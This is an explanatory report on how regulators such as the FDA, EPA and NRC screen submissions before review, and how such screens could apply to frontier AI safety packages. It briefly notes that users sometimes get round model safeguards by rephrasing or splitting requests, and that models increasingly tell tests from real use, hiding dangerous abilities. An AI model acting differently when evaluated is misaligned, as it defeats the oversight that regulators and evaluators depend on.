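# Screening frontier AI submissions before review, and what happens when the model keeps changing

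## What is the difference between screening a submission and reviewing it?

Regulators who decide whether a product may go on sale often screen the application before they review the product. Staff check whether the required documents have arrived and, under some rules, whether the test data are of a kind that could settle the question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, works this way. Developers of advanced AI models also produce test results and safety documents, and a reviewer who receives them must likewise first decide whether to start work or send the package back.

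In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model and sends a reviewer its submission, which consists of the documents, test results and product access the reviewer will rely on. The reviewer's rules call for testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. The submission includes a long report on the cyber tests but no report on biological tests. It also doesn't record which version of the model the cyber testers used, although the developer made several versions in the weeks before the report.

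### Three questions about one package

A completeness screen checks whether a submission contains every required item, without assessing the quality of those items. A staff member with a list can see that the biological report is missing without understanding any of the cyber report.

Suppose the developer now sends the biological report. A reader who knows something about AI testing will still notice that the cyber results may come from an older version than the one due for release. If so, they can't support a decision about the new version, however careful the testers were. An evidence screen should catch this. It is a quick check, made before anyone weighs the evidence, that the submission contains the kind of evidence a decision would need. If the reviewer added the version record to the list of required items, the completeness screen would catch a missing record, but it would still take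 an evidence screen to catch one that names the wrong version.

The developer supplies the record, and the versions match. The reviewer can now begin substantive review, which is the full assessment of whether the product meets the standard for release. The reviewer reads both reports and finds that the model, with all its protections switched on, gave beginners real help towards a biological weapon. The model therefore does not meet the standard, even though both screens worked correctly and the package is complete and contains the right kind of evidence. Likewise, the package that the reviewer first sent back might have concerned a harmless model.

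The FDA draws the same distinctions for its premarket approval application (PMA), the route to market for the highest-risk medical devices. Under the FDA's *Acceptance and Filing Reviews for Premarket Approval Applications (PMAs)* (2019), staff first conduct an acceptance review for completeness, then a filing review for the "basic adequacy" of the technical material, and then the substantive review. In the filing review, staff ask whether the company collected its data on the final design of the device, a question much like the one raised by the missing version record. If the company changed the design during or after the main studies in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness, and gives no reason why the old data still apply, staff should not file the application. They should not refuse to file an application because of bad results. If they find reports of device failures, they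 should pass the application on to the reviewers whose job is to weigh them.

In practice, screening and review overlap. FDA staff make one check of the evidence at the acceptance stage, turning away an application that on its face offers nothing better than isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinion. According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, a web page for applicants, the agency may also refuse to file data that are "not capable of withstanding rigorous scientific review", which is hard to establish without starting the review. The difference between an evidence screen and a substantive review therefore depends on how deeply the screener reads, and a regulator has to set that depth in advance. The two screens, with their deadlines and possible outcomes, form a gateway.

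### What a screen is for

The most obvious purpose of screening is to save experts' time. In another of the FDA's routes to market, the premarket notification or 510(k), a company has to establish that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022) says that the agency's checklists of the early 1990s dealt largely with administrative items and left out content that reviewers needed. As a result, the agency accepted many inadequate submissions. Staff then spent significant time writing long letters to ask for the missing content, and reviews frequently took longer. This shows that a checklist of the wrong items doesn't save time. It is weak evidence that the stricter checklist worked, because the agency was offering its own diagnosis in support of that checklist.

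A screen also lets a regulator start the review clock fairly. This clock is the time the reviewer has to decide, with rules on when it starts and stops. For a PMA, the FDA has 180 days, counted from the day it received the application, or the later amendment, that made the file complete enough to pass both screens. If the reviewer of the invented submission also had 180 days, and the first package arrived on 1 March and the missing items on 20 April, the deadline would be 17 October instead of 28 August. The reviewer would lose no days waiting for the developer. The developer gets some protection too, because the days that staff spend on the successful screen count toward the 180, and the starting date doesn't change if staff later ask for something they should have noticed was missing.

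A published checklist tells applicants what the reviewer expects before they submit anything. The FDA recommended that companies fill in the 510(k) checklist themselves and note where each item appears in the submission. When staff refused a submission, they were to return the completed checklist with the missing items marked. The applicant can use this record of what was missing, and when, to fix the submission or dispute the refusal. Others can later use it to judge whether the regulator treats applicants alike.

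### Acceptance is not a finding of safety

The main danger of screening is that people may mistake acceptance for approval, and developers have a strong commercial reason not to correct them. The FDA warns in its PMA guidance that a decision to accept or file an application does not imply that the data demonstrate reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and does not assure approval. The agency can still issue an order denying approval after it files an application.

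American device law goes further and restricts what companies can say. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), neither submitting a 510(k) nor the FDA's later finding that the device is substantially equivalent "in any way" denotes official approval. A company that creates an impression of approval by pointing to its compliance with the notification rules has misbranded its device, as the text in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, last updated in January 2025, confirms. The law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) discusses FDA warning letters to firms that had presented registration or notification as approval.

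These rules concern registration and findings of equivalence, not screening, so they are evidence only by analogy. A finding of equivalence comes at the end of a real review. If companies overstate even that, they will find it easier still to overstate a letter that confirms only that the documents have arrived, and buyers of an AI model are unlikely to know the difference.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating such models with a system modeled on aircraft certification, uses the term in roughly this sense. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined it as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed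 apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous, and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

Developers train these models by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Those strengths are the model's weights, in effect a very large file of numbers. Post-training is training after this first large run, and it can change both what the model can do and how it behaves, for example by making it more likely to refuse risky instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, instead of from larger models alone.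 One product name can therefore cover several sets of weights with a common origin and different abilities, which is why the invented submission needed a version record.

A tester encounters a harness and safeguards as well as the model's weights. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that can only answer questions may do poorly on a hacking task that the same weights can complete with a harness that lets them run commands and keep notes. Safeguards are measures to keep a model from causing harm or helping people cause it, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring use. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*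 notes that users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A useful version record would therefore have to identify the weights, harness and safeguards used in the test.

The cyber report in the invented submission describes a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, here mostly dangerous abilities such as cyberattack or help with weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. An evidence screen can establish that a test is of the right kind and concerns the right version, but substantive review has to judge how much the result is worth.

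Developers usually present their results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. A safety case is more demanding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also limits the argument to a specific purpose and operating context, so a case for a chatbot does not automatically apply to the same model with access to a company's servers.

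Feakins and colleagues criticize the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far for relying too heavily on tests around release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during trials. They also describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. This matters for screening because if a screener checks only whether the package includes a safety case, some developers will pass the screen with a bad one.

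### Approval and the weaker regimes

The effect of a refusal at the gateway depends on the law behind it. Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell or release a product until a regulator has seen required tests and given permission. *Certified Safe* gives the FDA's control of medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types as the leading American examples. It traces the first to 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The review deadline also limits how much scrutiny a product can receive, and the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a new drug. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962.

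A duty to notify requires a developer to tell an authority certain facts, such as that it has trained a large model or is about to release one, but the developer need not wait for permission. A duty to publish requires it to make a document public, but no official has to read it. In voluntary testing, the developer invites outsiders to examine the model and remains free to release it whatever they find. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished ways to show regulators what developers are doing (registration and reporting) from ways to secure compliance with safety standards (voluntary certification, supervision with penalties, and licensing). They expected voluntary certification to be insufficient without government intervention. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary, though a small number of legal regimes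 were beginning to turn some practices into requirements.

A regime's name does not reliably show its type. A 510(k) is called a "notification", yet according to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding*, a device is misbranded if the company has not obtained the clearance that the 510(k) process requires. Regimes are better distinguished by whether the developer may proceed before the authority responds. Under approval regulation it may not, and an incomplete submission keeps the product off the market until the developer fixes it. Under a bare duty to notify, an incomplete notice may break the law without delaying the release. A voluntary tester who sends a package back has even less power, since the developer can decline to send another.

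## How do regulators decide that a submission is complete?

Refusing a submission before review can keep a product off the market, so the rules must specify who may refuse, on what grounds and how quickly. The FDA's procedure for 510(k)s, the device notifications described above, is a useful first case because the agency has published both its staff's paper checklist and the electronic form that has largely replaced it.

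### The checklist for medical devices

Before using the checklist, the FDA confirms that the company has paid the fee and sent a valid electronic file. If either is missing, the company usually receives a hold letter within 7 days and then has 180 days to fix the problem, according to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, a web page for applicants. Otherwise it receives an acknowledgment letter, which the agency stresses is not permission to sell.

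The lead reviewer, who will also run the substantive review, then has 15 calendar days from receipt to complete the acceptance review. Under the FDA's 2022 refuse-to-accept policy, the reviewer begins with seven preliminary questions, mostly about whether the notification is eligible for this review. For example, the product must be a type of device that can use the 510(k) route. If the company relies on clinical studies, the reviewer also checks whether it is on a list of firms whose data the agency has questioned because of fraud or similar acts.

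The checklist for an ordinary 510(k) is 35 pages long. The reviewer marks each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Required items include a statement of what the device is for, a description of how it works, the name of the "predicate" (the device already on sale that the company compares its own to) and full reports of any performance tests. Staff don't normally refuse a submission because it lacks a table of contents, but they do if it is so disorganized that they can't find the information they need.

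Reviewers mark an item "yes" if it is present, even if it looks weak. If a company supplies a full test report whose results seem too poor to support the device, the reviewer still marks "yes" and leaves the problem for the substantive review. The reviewer may send the company the concern as an "observation", but the company doesn't have to respond to it for its notification to be accepted.

An explanation for leaving something out also counts as "yes". A company whose device touches the patient's tissue would usually include an assessment of whether the materials are toxic, but it can instead explain why it hasn't done one, perhaps because the device is identical to its predicate in every relevant respect. Staff judge that explanation later, in the substantive review. This keeps the screen quick and leaves reviewers little room to disagree, but it also makes the screen easy to pass. If a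 reviewer of AI submissions adopted the same rule, the developer in the earlier example could have passed with no biological tests by writing a paragraph on why its model didn't need them.

For a few items, the reviewer checks more than whether the material is present. The description of the device must be consistent throughout the submission, and the company must have used the same predicate in its comparative tests as it names in its argument. A reviewer can check both by comparing two pages. Checking the predicate comes close to screening the evidence, because it shows whether the tests concern the right product.

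If a required item is missing and the company has not explained why, staff should generally refuse the notification, with a manager's agreement. But they can also decide that they don't need the item, or ask the company for it informally if there is time to read the answer before the 15 days run out. After a refusal, the notification goes on hold, and the company has 180 days to send what is missing. It pays no new fee and normally doesn't have to resend the rest. Staff then have another 15 days to check the new material, and they can refuse the notification again. If the company doesn't send a complete response within the 180 days, the FDA treats the notification as withdrawn.

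The agency also has a deadline. If staff don't finish the acceptance review within 15 days, the notification moves into substantive review automatically. Reviewers can still ask for missing items at that stage, but they can no longer refuse to accept the notification.

### A worked timeline

Suppose the FDA refuses a notification on 15 March. The company sends the missing items on 1 April, and the FDA accepts the notification on 10 April. As with a PMA, the review clock starts on 1 April, the day the agency received the material that completed the file.

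The agency aims to decide within 90 "FDA days". These are calendar days, not counting days when the notification is on hold while the company answers a formal request for additional information. If there are no holds, the 90 days end on 30 June.

If the clock had started on the day of acceptance, the goal would have been 9 July, and staff could have gained time by accepting slowly. The actual rule prevents this, but the recorded review time can be shorter than the applicant's wait. If the first version arrived on 1 March, the company waits 121 days for a decision that the FDA records as taking 90.

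Holds during the substantive review lengthen the wait further. The lead reviewer should contact the company about any remaining problems within 60 days of receipt, here by 31 May. If the reviewer sends a formal request for more information that day and a complete answer arrives on 30 June, the goal moves to 30 July. The company has at most 180 days to answer such a request, with no extensions. A submission can therefore pass a screen that checks only whether the required items are present, then face a longer delay during review.

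### What the electronic template changed

Very few new notifications should follow the checklist procedure today, because since 1 October 2023 companies have had to prepare 510(k)s with eSTAR (electronic Submission Template And Resource), a free interactive PDF. The FDA's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions* (2023) exempts only certain later correspondence, such as appeals and requests to withdraw, and the agency does not intend to grant waivers. The FDA still lists the 2022 checklist policy as final, however, and its page for applicants still describes the checklist route for submissions sent as ordinary electronic copies.

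The template is a long set of questions that change according to the answers. If a company says it relies on clinical testing, for example, the form prompts it to attach the clinical documents and any financial disclosures. Once the company has completed every necessary section, a message at the top of the form changes to "eSTAR Complete". The agency's online portal verifies this automatically, so the FDA does not expect to receive incomplete templates or to put them through the refuse-to-accept process. In effect, the company now does most of the completeness screening itself before submitting.

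Software can detect an empty field much more easily than a false answer. A company that wrongly states that its device touches no tissue could presumably skip the questions about toxic materials and still produce a form that appears complete. FDA staff therefore carry out a technical screening, which the agency expects to finish within 15 days of receiving the submission. They check that the answers accurately describe the device (the guidance's example is tissue contact) and that each question calling for a document has at least one relevant attachment, so an unrelated file uploaded under "Software Description" should fail.

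If the submission fails, it goes on hold until the company sends a complete replacement, which is again due within 180 days. This is stricter than the checklist procedure, which usually let the company send only the missing pages. If the submission passes, the clock starts on the day the FDA received it. The guidance gives no example for a replacement, but if the same rule applies, one that arrives on 1 April and passes would also have a goal of 30 June.

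With the template, FDA staff now spend less time counting documents and more time checking that the answers are true. This was possible because the FDA already had a detailed list of what a complete 510(k) contains, built up over decades of similar submissions. The template also mirrors the internal one that reviewers use to write up their assessments.

### Drug applications and filing over protest

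The FDA takes longer to screen new drug applications than 510(k) submissions, and drug applicants have a right that the 510(k) policy does not offer. Under section 314.101 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*), the agency decides whether to file a new drug application within 60 days of receiving it. Filing means that the agency has found the application "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review".

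The regulation has two lists of grounds for refusal. On the grounds in paragraph (d), the FDA *may* refuse. They include:

- an incomplete application form, or an application in the wrong format;
- a missing English translation or environmental assessment;
- no statement that each laboratory study followed the rules on good practice, or that each clinical study followed the rules on ethical review and informed consent;
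- an application that does not "on its face" contain the information that the law requires.

The FDA *will* refuse an application on any of the grounds in paragraph (e). These cover applications that the agency can't consider under these rules regardless of their content, for instance because the product needs a license under a different statute.

Most of the discretionary grounds, like the device checklist, concern whether a required item is present. A company that broke the rules on laboratory practice can even satisfy the relevant item by briefly stating why. The words "on its face" are harder to apply. They clearly cover a missing trial report, and arguably also a report that any informed reader would see lacks what the law demands. In the second case, staff are looking at what kind of evidence was submitted as well as whether it is there.

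The timing also differs from the device rules. When the FDA agrees to file an application, the filing date is 60 days after receipt and starts a 180-day period that the regulation calls the "filing clock". An application that arrives on 1 March has a filing date of 30 April, and its filing clock runs out on 27 October. By that date the FDA must approve the drug or, if the applicant has asked for a hearing, offer the opportunity for one. A separate provision calls for the FDA to answer sooner, within 180 days of receipt, with either an approval or a letter withholding it.

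An applicant who disagrees with the FDA's refusal to file an application on discretionary grounds has 30 days to request an informal conference. After the conference, the applicant can ask the FDA to file the application anyway, with or without corrections, and the agency must do so. This is called filing over protest, and it prevents overly strict screeners from permanently keeping an application from reviewers over a disputed point of completeness. An applicant refused on mandatory grounds has no such right and can only amend the application and resubmit it.

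Protesting a refusal delays the application, because the new filing date is 60 days after the company requests a conference. If the FDA refuses the application above on 30 April and the company requests a conference on 15 May, the filing date becomes 14 July and the filing clock runs until 10 January. The company loses 75 days even if its protest was justified. It can insist on a review without fixing the defect, but the FDA may then refuse approval for the same reason. A copy of the drug rules published by CustomsMobile, a website that reposts federal regulations, includes the reasons given in a refusal-to-file letter among the grounds for refusing approval.

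### Pesticides: one screen for presence, another for adequacy

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register it. Congress set out the screens for these applications in the United States Code's *Pesticide registration service fees* (2022), which distinguishes more sharply than the FDA's rules do between whether the required material is present and whether it is adequate.

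EPA staff begin with a content screen. They check whether the applicant has paid the fee (or has paid at least a quarter and asked for a waiver of the rest), and whether the application "appears to contain" the necessary forms, data and draft label. The statute requires the EPA to automate this work as far as practicable. According to the EPA's *21-Day Content Screen*, the screen takes 21 days from the arrival of the application and fee, including any time the applicant needs for corrections. Staff fill in a worksheet with "yes", "no" and "not applicable" boxes, and telephone or email the applicant about anything missing.

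The preliminary technical screen comes next. The EPA must finish it within 45 days of the start of the decision period if it has 180 days or less to decide on the application, and within 90 days if it has longer. Staff check whether the application and data are accurate as well as complete, and compare them with the proposed label and any proposed limit on residues in food. They also decide whether the agency could grant the application, subject to full review.

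The agency's checklists show what this involves. On the EPA's *PRIA 3 Technical Screen* (2014), an older form for new active ingredients not for use on food, the reviewer confirms that the active and inert ingredients add up to 100% and that the formula matches the label. With the EPA's *Biopesticides and Pollution Prevention Division Technical Screen Checklist* (2023), staff compare the application form with the rest of the package. For instance, if the product comes in water-soluble packaging, the statement of its formula should list the film and the ink. A formula that added up to only 98% would pass the content screen, because the document is there, but fail the technical screen.

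It is harder to judge whether the agency *could* grant the application, and the EPA has worded this test in two ways. Its web page on the technical screen follows the statute, which requires material that could result in the granting of the application. The EPA's *Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026), a supplementary document for applicants, instead refers to material that could result in "rendering a decision". The difference would matter for an application with thorough studies showing that a pesticide is too dangerous to sell, because those studies support a refusal but probably could not lead to approval. Screeners might turn the application away under the statutory wording. Under the looser wording, they would pass it on to the reviewers, as FDA staff do when they find reports of device failures. The statute prevails if the two conflict, but a regulator who copied the test would have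 to choose between them, and the looser wording keeps screeners from doing the reviewers' work.

The pesticide rules also impose stricter consequences. If an application fails either screen and the applicant does not correct the failure within 10 business days of being notified, the statute requires the EPA to reject it. The EPA's *Application Submission and Screening*, a page for applicants, says only that the agency "may" reject an application still incomplete after 21 days. When the agency rejects an application, it keeps at least 25% of the fee. In the 2022 edition of the code, the fee for a new active ingredient for use on food was $1,079,356, so a rejected applicant would have lost at least $269,839. A device company pays no extra fee to resubmit a 510(k) that the FDA has refused to accept.

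Pesticide applicants have little recourse against a failed screen apart from fixing the problem. The fee law allows them to sue only over a missed decision deadline, and only two years after it has passed, though they keep any rights to sue under other parts of pesticide law. The EPA has ombudsmen who answer questions about the screens. For fiscal years 2023 to 2027, it must also publish an annual report that includes the number of applications that passed and failed each screen.

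### Reject, ask for more, or decide anyway

A regulator that finds a gap can reject the submission, ask for what is missing, or decide using the information it has. The consultation version of the UK Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* allows the Commission to choose among all three according to the circumstances. If the Commission decides using the information it has, the gap may count against the applicant. The Commission keeps the application fee even when it rejects an application as incomplete.

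Most respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation agreed that the wording made the policy clearer, but some found it ambiguous about when the Commission would reject an application and when it would ask for more information. Some wanted a clearer statement of what a complete application contains, and extra time to correct genuine mistakes. They also thought it unreasonable to keep the whole fee while the application process needed improvement. The Commission replied that in practice its staff always write to the applicant first, listing what is missing, and reject the application only if the information doesn't arrive within 10 working days. It accepted that its guidance on complete applications could be better.

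Asking for missing material before rejecting a submission is sensible when the applicant can supply it quickly, such as by sending a document it already has. This works less well when the applicant would have to run a new study, because a 10-day extension is too short and a longer one leaves staff with a file they can't use. Rejection is better in that case, as long as the applicant can resubmit without starting over. It also discourages companies from sending half-finished packages to secure a place in the queue, especially if they lose part of the fee.

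Regulators can decide based on what the applicant has submitted, which suits a dispute about whether the missing item is needed at all. An applicant can choose this route by filing over protest, and the 510(k) rule on missed deadlines applies it when the FDA is late. It is safe only where the applicant bears the burden of proof. If a product may go on sale unless the regulator finds a fault, a company could benefit from leaving out the test most likely to reveal one.

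Regulators also differ in how much help they give before an application. The FDA encourages device companies, especially those with new kinds of products, to consult its staff before they submit, and the EPA encourages pesticide applicants to contact an ombudsman. The Gambling Commission gives only general advice. It argues that detailed help would create a conflict of interest, because it must later judge the application, and that its fees do not cover such help.

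### The screens compared

| Who checks | What they check | Time limit | Possible outcomes | Applicant's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA lead reviewer, 510(k) checklist (now largely replaced) | Presence of each required item, or of a reason for leaving it out | 15 calendar days from receipt | Accept; refuse and put on hold; automatic substantive review if staff miss the limit | Send the missing items within 180 days, with no new fee |
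| FDA portal and staff, 510(k) template | Software: completed form. Staff: accurate answers and relevant attachments | About 15 days from receipt | Pass; put on hold | Send a complete replacement within 180 days |
| FDA staff, new drug application | Whether the application is complete enough to review | 60 days from receipt | File; refuse to file | Discretionary grounds: conference, then filing over protest. Mandatory grounds: amend and resubmit |
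| EPA staff, content screen | Fee, and apparent presence of forms, data and draft label | 21 days from receipt of application and fee, including corrections | Pass; ask for corrections; reject | Correct the gap in time; ombudsman for questions |
| EPA staff, technical screen | Accuracy, consistency with the label, and whether the agency could grant the application | 45 or 90 days from the start of the decision period | Pass; notify of failure; reject if uncorrected | Correct within 10 business days; no court review of the screen under the fee law |
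| Gambling Commission licensing staff | Whether the application and supporting information are complete | None stated for the check itself | Ask for more; reject; decide on what is there | Supply the information within 10 working days; no refund after rejection |

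## Do evidence screens catch weak submissions, and when are they worth their cost?

A screen can produce a wrongful refusal, where staff turn away a submission that could have supported a decision, or a wrongful acceptance, where they let through one that could not. Both can happen even when staff follow the rules perfectly, because the rules may require them to check for the wrong thing. Four cases give some idea of how this works out in practice: American applications to sell e-cigarettes, build a nuclear reactor and market drugs, and European registrations of chemicals.

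### E-cigarettes: millions of applications and a disputed test

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended this rule to e-cigarettes in 2016, and companies with products already on sale eventually had until 9 September 2020 to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025), the FDA must deny an application that doesn't show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh the chance that smokers will switch or quit against the chance that people who use no tobacco will start.

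By the deadline, over 500 companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products. On 9 August 2021, the FDA (2021) announced that it had refused to file JD Nova Group's applications for about 4.5 million of these products. The company had not supplied an adequate environmental assessment, which the FDA's rules require for every authorization. It had to take the products off the market or risk enforcement, but it could resubmit at any time.

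The same gap led to an even larger refusal in February 2023, when the agency declined to accept one applicant's paperwork for about 17 million products. The FDA (2023) counted nearly 26 million products across all applications, of which it had authorized 23. The two refusals, both over one kind of document, had therefore screened out about 83% of the products.

That percentage overstates the screen's power. The 17 million products were liquids in many combinations of bottle size, nicotine strength and flavor, and the FDA counted each combination as a separate application. *Why the FDA Denied 4.5 Million Product Applications From One Vape Company*, an article in Filter, a magazine that favors reducing the harm from drug use, notes that many of JD Nova's products had never been on the market. JD Nova was one of more than 500 companies that applied. Still, the FDA had to deal with every application,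 and staff can spot a missing document far faster than they can assess a study.

The FDA's refusals were justified under its own rules, since they required an environmental assessment and the companies could apply again. But an environmental assessment provides almost no evidence about whether a flavored liquid helps smokers give up cigarettes, so the refusals shortened the queue without evaluating the products' effects on health.

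The FDA also tried a test of the health evidence. In an internal memo of July 2021, it stated that it would probably deny an application that had neither a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people at random to different products, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. According to an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the agency wrote the memo ten months after the application deadline and called the absence of both kinds of study a "fatal flaw".

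This test was an evidence screen, because staff could apply it by looking at what kind of study the company had sent, without weighing the results. The consequence of failing was harsher than usual, though, since the company would probably receive a final denial instead of getting its package back, as it would after failing a filing review.

The test also checked for the wrong thing. The law allows the FDA to rely on other "valid scientific evidence", and before the deadline the agency had told companies that it did not expect long-term studies. A company with good evidence of another kind would have failed. In August 2021, the FDA replaced the memo with one that accepted other types of study. These had to reliably measure whether people switched products or smoked less over time, and compare users of flavored products with users of tobacco-flavored ones. The agency needed to know whether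 sweet flavors help adult smokers enough to outweigh their appeal to teenagers, and the new criteria were much closer to that question.

The FDA then denied applications for about 55,000 flavored products, separately from its refusal to file JD Nova's 4.5 million. In September 2021, it also denied applications from two makers of flavored liquids, Wages and White Lion Investments and Vapetasia. They sued, arguing that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court agreed with them. But on 2 April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the appeals court had been wrong to set the denials aside, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

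The Court found the denials consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. It also held that the tobacco law did not require the agency to specify in advance exactly which comparisons it wanted, so the FDA could develop its standard as it decided applications. The ruling gives an American regulator considerable freedom to tighten an evidence standard as it learns.

However, the Court did not endorse the July test. It accepted the FDA's claim that the agency had not applied that test to these companies, although this is hard to reconcile with the memo, according to the article in Reason. The justices also declined to decide whether the FDA should have set its requirements through a formal rule. They sent one issue, about the companies' marketing plans, back to the appeals court. The FDA had not read the plans because, it said, no restriction so far had kept such products from young people.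 Before the Supreme Court, the FDA did not dispute that this was an error, only that the error mattered.

An evidence screen saves time because staff stop reading once they find that something essential is missing. If a regulator has told applicants that the unread part matters too, as with the marketing plans, a court may ask whether that part could have changed the outcome.

We don't know how many sound applications the July test would have turned away, partly because it lasted only about a month. By January 2025, the FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarette products, none in a sweet flavor. These decisions can't answer the question, because they reflect the FDA's own judgment of the evidence, which the companies dispute. The screening stage itself is also still in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Nicotine Pouch Manufacturer Challenges FDA Refusal to Review* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which Fontem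 US alleges that the FDA broke federal law by refusing to file its application for some of its nicotine pouches.

### A reactor application accepted with known gaps

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the opposite mistake with the Aurora, a very small reactor that the company Oklo wanted to build in Idaho. Oklo applied for a license on 11 March 2020. The NRC was used to licensing commercial reactors cooled by ordinary water, and this was the first application for an advanced reactor cooled another way.

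NRC staff screened the evidence as well as the paperwork. They audited Oklo's files from 8 April to 27 May. Mazza (2020), in *Summary of Audit for the Oklo Power LLC Aurora Combined License Application*, describes the purpose as verifying that the detailed calculations behind the application existed. The staff also wanted to estimate how much work a review would take.

The NRC's denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), gives the agency's account of what followed. During the acceptance review, staff found so many gaps in the application that they could not schedule the full review. Normally they would have sent Oklo a list of the gaps and held the application for up to six months while the company filled them. Instead, the NRC accepted the application on 5 June 2020 and devised a two-step process. Staff would first spend about five months getting the missing information on four basic topics, then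 set a schedule and begin the detailed review.

World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reports that the agency gave two reasons for this. It had no precedent for judging whether such an application was acceptable, and new reactors were in the national interest, which Congress had recently endorsed in a law. In its public announcement, the NRC (2020) added that accepting the application did not indicate whether it would grant the license.

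The missing material was central to the safety argument. Oklo had concluded that its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident it considered believable, would release no radioactivity. In a November 2020 letter, *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review*, NRC staff asked how the company had searched for possible accidents and why it had ruled some out. They asked for data to support Oklo's assumption that the fuel would hold all radioactive fission products, pointing to published data from an older experimental reactor that seemed to show some escaping. They also asked why Oklo believed that no feature of the reactor needed to be classed as safety-related.

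Much of the remaining review would depend on these answers. Oklo's requests for exemptions from the usual emergency planning rules, for instance, depended on the claim that no accident would release radioactivity. By November 2020 staff had closed only one of the four topics, the question of which regulations applied. They had merged another into the classification of equipment and extended the first step without setting a new end date.

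In December 2020, Oklo asked the NRC to pause its review. In July 2021 it sent two general reports on its methods, which NRC staff found too conceptual to review. It sent revised versions in October, but staff found nothing substantial in them that was new. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, 22 months after it arrived, because Oklo had not supplied the necessary information. The NRC made no finding on the reactor's safety in its denial, and Oklo was free to apply again.

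The NRC therefore accepted too much. Its staff found the gaps within three months, but the agency went ahead anyway. Screening out deficient submissions works only if the regulator is willing to act on what staff find.

One argument for the NRC's choice is that Oklo could hardly have known what a complete application for such a reactor looked like when the NRC had little precedent. The first step also worked as a second, longer screen, since staff never began the detailed review. But the five months became 19, about half of which the NRC attributes to the pause Oklo requested. The choice also burdened members of the public. Anyone who might be affected had 60 days from the hearing notice to seek to intervene, so opponents had to respond to an application whose accident analysis was still unsettled.

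Early consultation did not prevent the trouble either. Oklo had discussed many subjects with NRC staff before applying, but according to the NRC it did not act on their feedback, and it later changed the design in ways that made some of the discussions less relevant. Nuclear Engineering International has since reported that Oklo and the NRC were using a readiness assessment, in which staff read an applicant's material before the formal application. Oklo has also pursued a separate route through the US Department of Energy, which has approved a preliminary safety analysis for the Aurora, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*.

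### Chemical dossiers that were complete but inadequate

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register their substances with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit safety information in a dossier. *Advancing REACH*, Ökopol's study of how to improve these dossiers, examines the law's two checks on them as separate legal mechanisms. Dossiers first go through a completeness check, and ECHA later evaluates some of them to see whether the information complies with the law.

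German authorities spent five months checking the quality of 1,932 registered dossiers from 2010 by hand, according to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015), a set of slides on the research. They looked at seven important "endpoints", the properties or hazards on which companies must provide information. *REACH Compliance*, a report published by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), states that only one dossier met the requirements on all seven. The checkers reached no firm conclusion on 42% of the dossiers.

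They often found that the company had tested a material that didn't match the substance it was registering, or hadn't followed the appropriate test guidelines. A completeness screen misses both faults because it only checks that the dossier contains a study. A quick comparison of the test material with the registered substance would catch the first fault. The same kind of comparison would reveal that a developer had tested an older version of its AI model.

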